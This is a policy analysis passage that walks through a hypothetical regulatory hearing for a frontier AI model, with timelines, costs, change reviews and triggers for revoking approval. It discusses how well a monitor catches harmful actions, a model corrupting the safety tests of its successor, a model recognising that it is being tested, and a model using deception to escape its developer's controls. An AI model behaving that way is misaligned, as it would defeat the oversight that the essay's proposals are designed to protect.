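Preparation starts six months before Halden applies, when it begins to train H4. The regulator and Halden agree on what the company must prove and how, as *Certified Safe* proposes. The panel chooses two intervenors and pays them an advance, and their experts sign confidentiality agreements.

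| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Halden submits its safety case and test data, and publishes the public version |
| 7 | The staff accept the application as complete or send it back |
| 21 | The intervenors submit their contentions |
| 28 | Hearing officers decide which contentions to admit |
| 28–56 | Experts question Halden and request tests; Halden has five days to answer each request |
| 60 | The intervenors submit their findings, and the staff submit a draft evaluation |
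| 67 | Halden replies |
| 70–71 | The committee holds a hearing, partly in closed session |
| 77 | The committee publishes its advice |
| 87 | The regulator answers each finding in writing |
| 90 | The regulator decides |

The first intervenor, a consumer group, contends that H4 will put people out of work. The hearing officers reject this contention because it does not challenge any claim in the safety case. The group also points out that Halden tested the monitor while H4 was writing out its reasoning at length, although most customers will choose a cheaper setting with much less written reasoning. The hearing officers admit this second contention, and a government laboratory repeats the test on the cheaper setting, where the monitor stops only 81 percent of harmful actions.

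Halden expects ten million tasks a month and estimates that H4 will attempt a harmful action in one out of every 100,000, or 100 times a month. The monitor would miss two of these attempts if it catches 98 percent, and 19 if it catches 81 percent. Halden replies that most of them would do little damage.

The second intervenor, a research nonprofit, suspects that Halden has underestimated how much information H4 can provide about dangerous viruses. Its experts spend a month checking the tests and find them sound. The group publishes that result and keeps its advance. The regulator now has better evidence on the question, even though the group's work produced no successful objection.

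The committee notices that Halden uses the same monitor to protect its own research computers, where a harmful action by H4 could corrupt the safety tests of Halden's next model. Neither intervenor raised this problem. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of risk a "precursor pathway", in which one model weakens the safeguards that a later model will face. The committee recommends that Halden require full written reasoning whenever H4 has access to an important system, and that a person approve each change H4 makes to the research computers.

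The regulator accepts the first recommendation. It rejects the second as too slow, explains why, and orders daily checks of a random sample of changes instead. It then approves H4 for 5 percent of Halden's customers for 60 days. If nothing serious happens, Halden can release it to everyone. The limited release provides evidence from real use, which is especially valuable if H4 can recognize a test.

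The costs are also invented, but the experts' hours match the roughly four months of full-time work Barrett's team put in, and the hourly rates are within the ranges California pays.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members | 8 people × 15 days × $1,500 | $180,000 |
| Committee staff | 3 people × 3 months | $150,000 |
| Hearing officers | 3 people × 20 days × $1,500 | $90,000 |
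| Intervenors' experts, paid in advance | 2 groups × 640 hours × $350 | $448,000 |
| Intervenors' lawyers, paid afterwards | 2 groups × 150 hours × $600 | $180,000 |
| Laboratory tests and computing | Fixed sum | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,448,000** |

*Certified Safe* estimated in 2024 that the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train, so the review would add less than 1.5 percent to the cost of training one. The delay could cost far more. If the staff could have finished alone in 60 days, and each extra day costs Halden and its customers $3 million, the additional 30 days would cost $90 million, about 62 times the review's budget.

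Developers therefore have a serious point when they say that AI moves too fast for hearings. The best reply is to do more of the work before the application arrives and to avoid repeating it. If Halden uses the same monitor for its next model, the committee can concentrate on what has changed.

The experts could probably also work faster than Barrett's team did. Its six members each worked about one day a week for three months, or about 78 working days in total. Working full time, they could in principle have put in the same hours in 13 working days. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review is possible. Their review also included only one round of criticism and no reply from the developer. The four weeks in the Halden example are therefore plausible but untested.

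The reply is much weaker for models that a developer uses internally. Halden could start using H4 in its research on the day that training ended. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. But a 90-day hearing before each internal use would stop much ordinary research, and Halden might have a better model by the time the hearing ended.

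The committee could instead review a developer's internal safeguards twice a year. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a similar schedule in a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Private verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to the government at least twice a year. Twice-yearly reviews would still come too late to stop a model that became dangerous between them, and nobody has a convincing way to hold full hearings fast enough to keep up with internal development.

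### What happens when the model changes

Developers keep changing their models after release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training, or new software built around a model, can alter its risks, and that it is hard to say when the result counts as a new product. The FDA has faced a similar question with medical software. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a developer can agree with the agency on a plan for future changes and then make those changes without another approval, though a new use still requires one.

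An AI regulator could ask whether a change weakens the evidence for any claim in the safety case, which is easier to answer than whether the model is new. Suppose Halden makes three changes in the year after H4's approval:

- It makes H4 run faster without affecting its answers. No claim depends on the speed, so Halden records the change in a public log.
- It wants H4 to work unsupervised for a week instead of two days. Halden never tested the monitor over such a long period, so the regulator orders a 21-day review of that claim alone. The consumer group's expert gets 80 paid hours, at a cost of $28,000.
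- It trains H4 on a large collection of biological data for drug companies. This could give H4 dangerous new abilities, so Halden must submit a new application, though it can reuse the evidence that still applies.

Halden would have a reason to describe every change as minor. The committee should therefore be able to demand a review of anything in the log, and the regulator should fine companies that leave changes out.

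An approval also needs to end when its evidence no longer holds. Barrett and colleagues want developers to say in advance what observed behavior would invalidate a safety case. They note that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind's case assumed its model lacked. For H4, one trigger could be the monitor's success rate falling below 95 percent in regular checks.

Another trigger could be a "critical safety incident", as the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defined it in a July summary of the FRONTIER Act. The term covers loss of control over a model. It also covers a model using deception to escape its developer's controls outside a planned test, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

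The regulator must also enforce any conditions it attaches to an approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI developer that misses a deadline for follow-up studies could lose permission to add new customers until it completes them.

None of this helps much if a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model and retrain it privately, and neither the developer nor the regulator can recall the copies. This objection has no satisfactory answer. The committee could ask before release what a skilled person might turn the model into, but it could not review the later versions.

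### Could AI tools make challenges cheaper?

A small group could use AI to search a long safety case for contradictions, compare it with the developer's earlier claims, and draft a contention in the required form. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a similar AI system for people who comment on draft regulations. It would explain the agency's documents, find the parts relevant to a person's concern, and help the person "frame their comments in terms the agency must address". *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system that lets the public read a particular version of an AI bill and publish a proposed revision. Neither tool is designed to test a developer's safety evidence.

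Suppose half of each group's 640 expert hours in the Halden case go to reading and drafting, and AI cuts that half by three-quarters. Each group would then need 400 hours and save $84,000. But it would still need access to the data, computing power for its own tests, and someone able to judge whether the AI's criticisms were right.

Easier drafting could also flood the regulator with plausible but empty objections. The limit of five contentions per group would help with intervenors, but the committee would need a way to sort the written comments from everyone else. It could use AI to cluster similar comments and have a person read at least one from each cluster in full.

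A challenger who uses the applicant's own model to look for flaws in the safety evidence is relying on the system under review. If the developer, the regulator's staff and the intervenors all use the same model, they may all miss the same flaws. Each intervenor should use at least one model from a different developer. For protected evidence, the regulator would have to run that model on its own secure system to keep confidential files from reaching a competitor.
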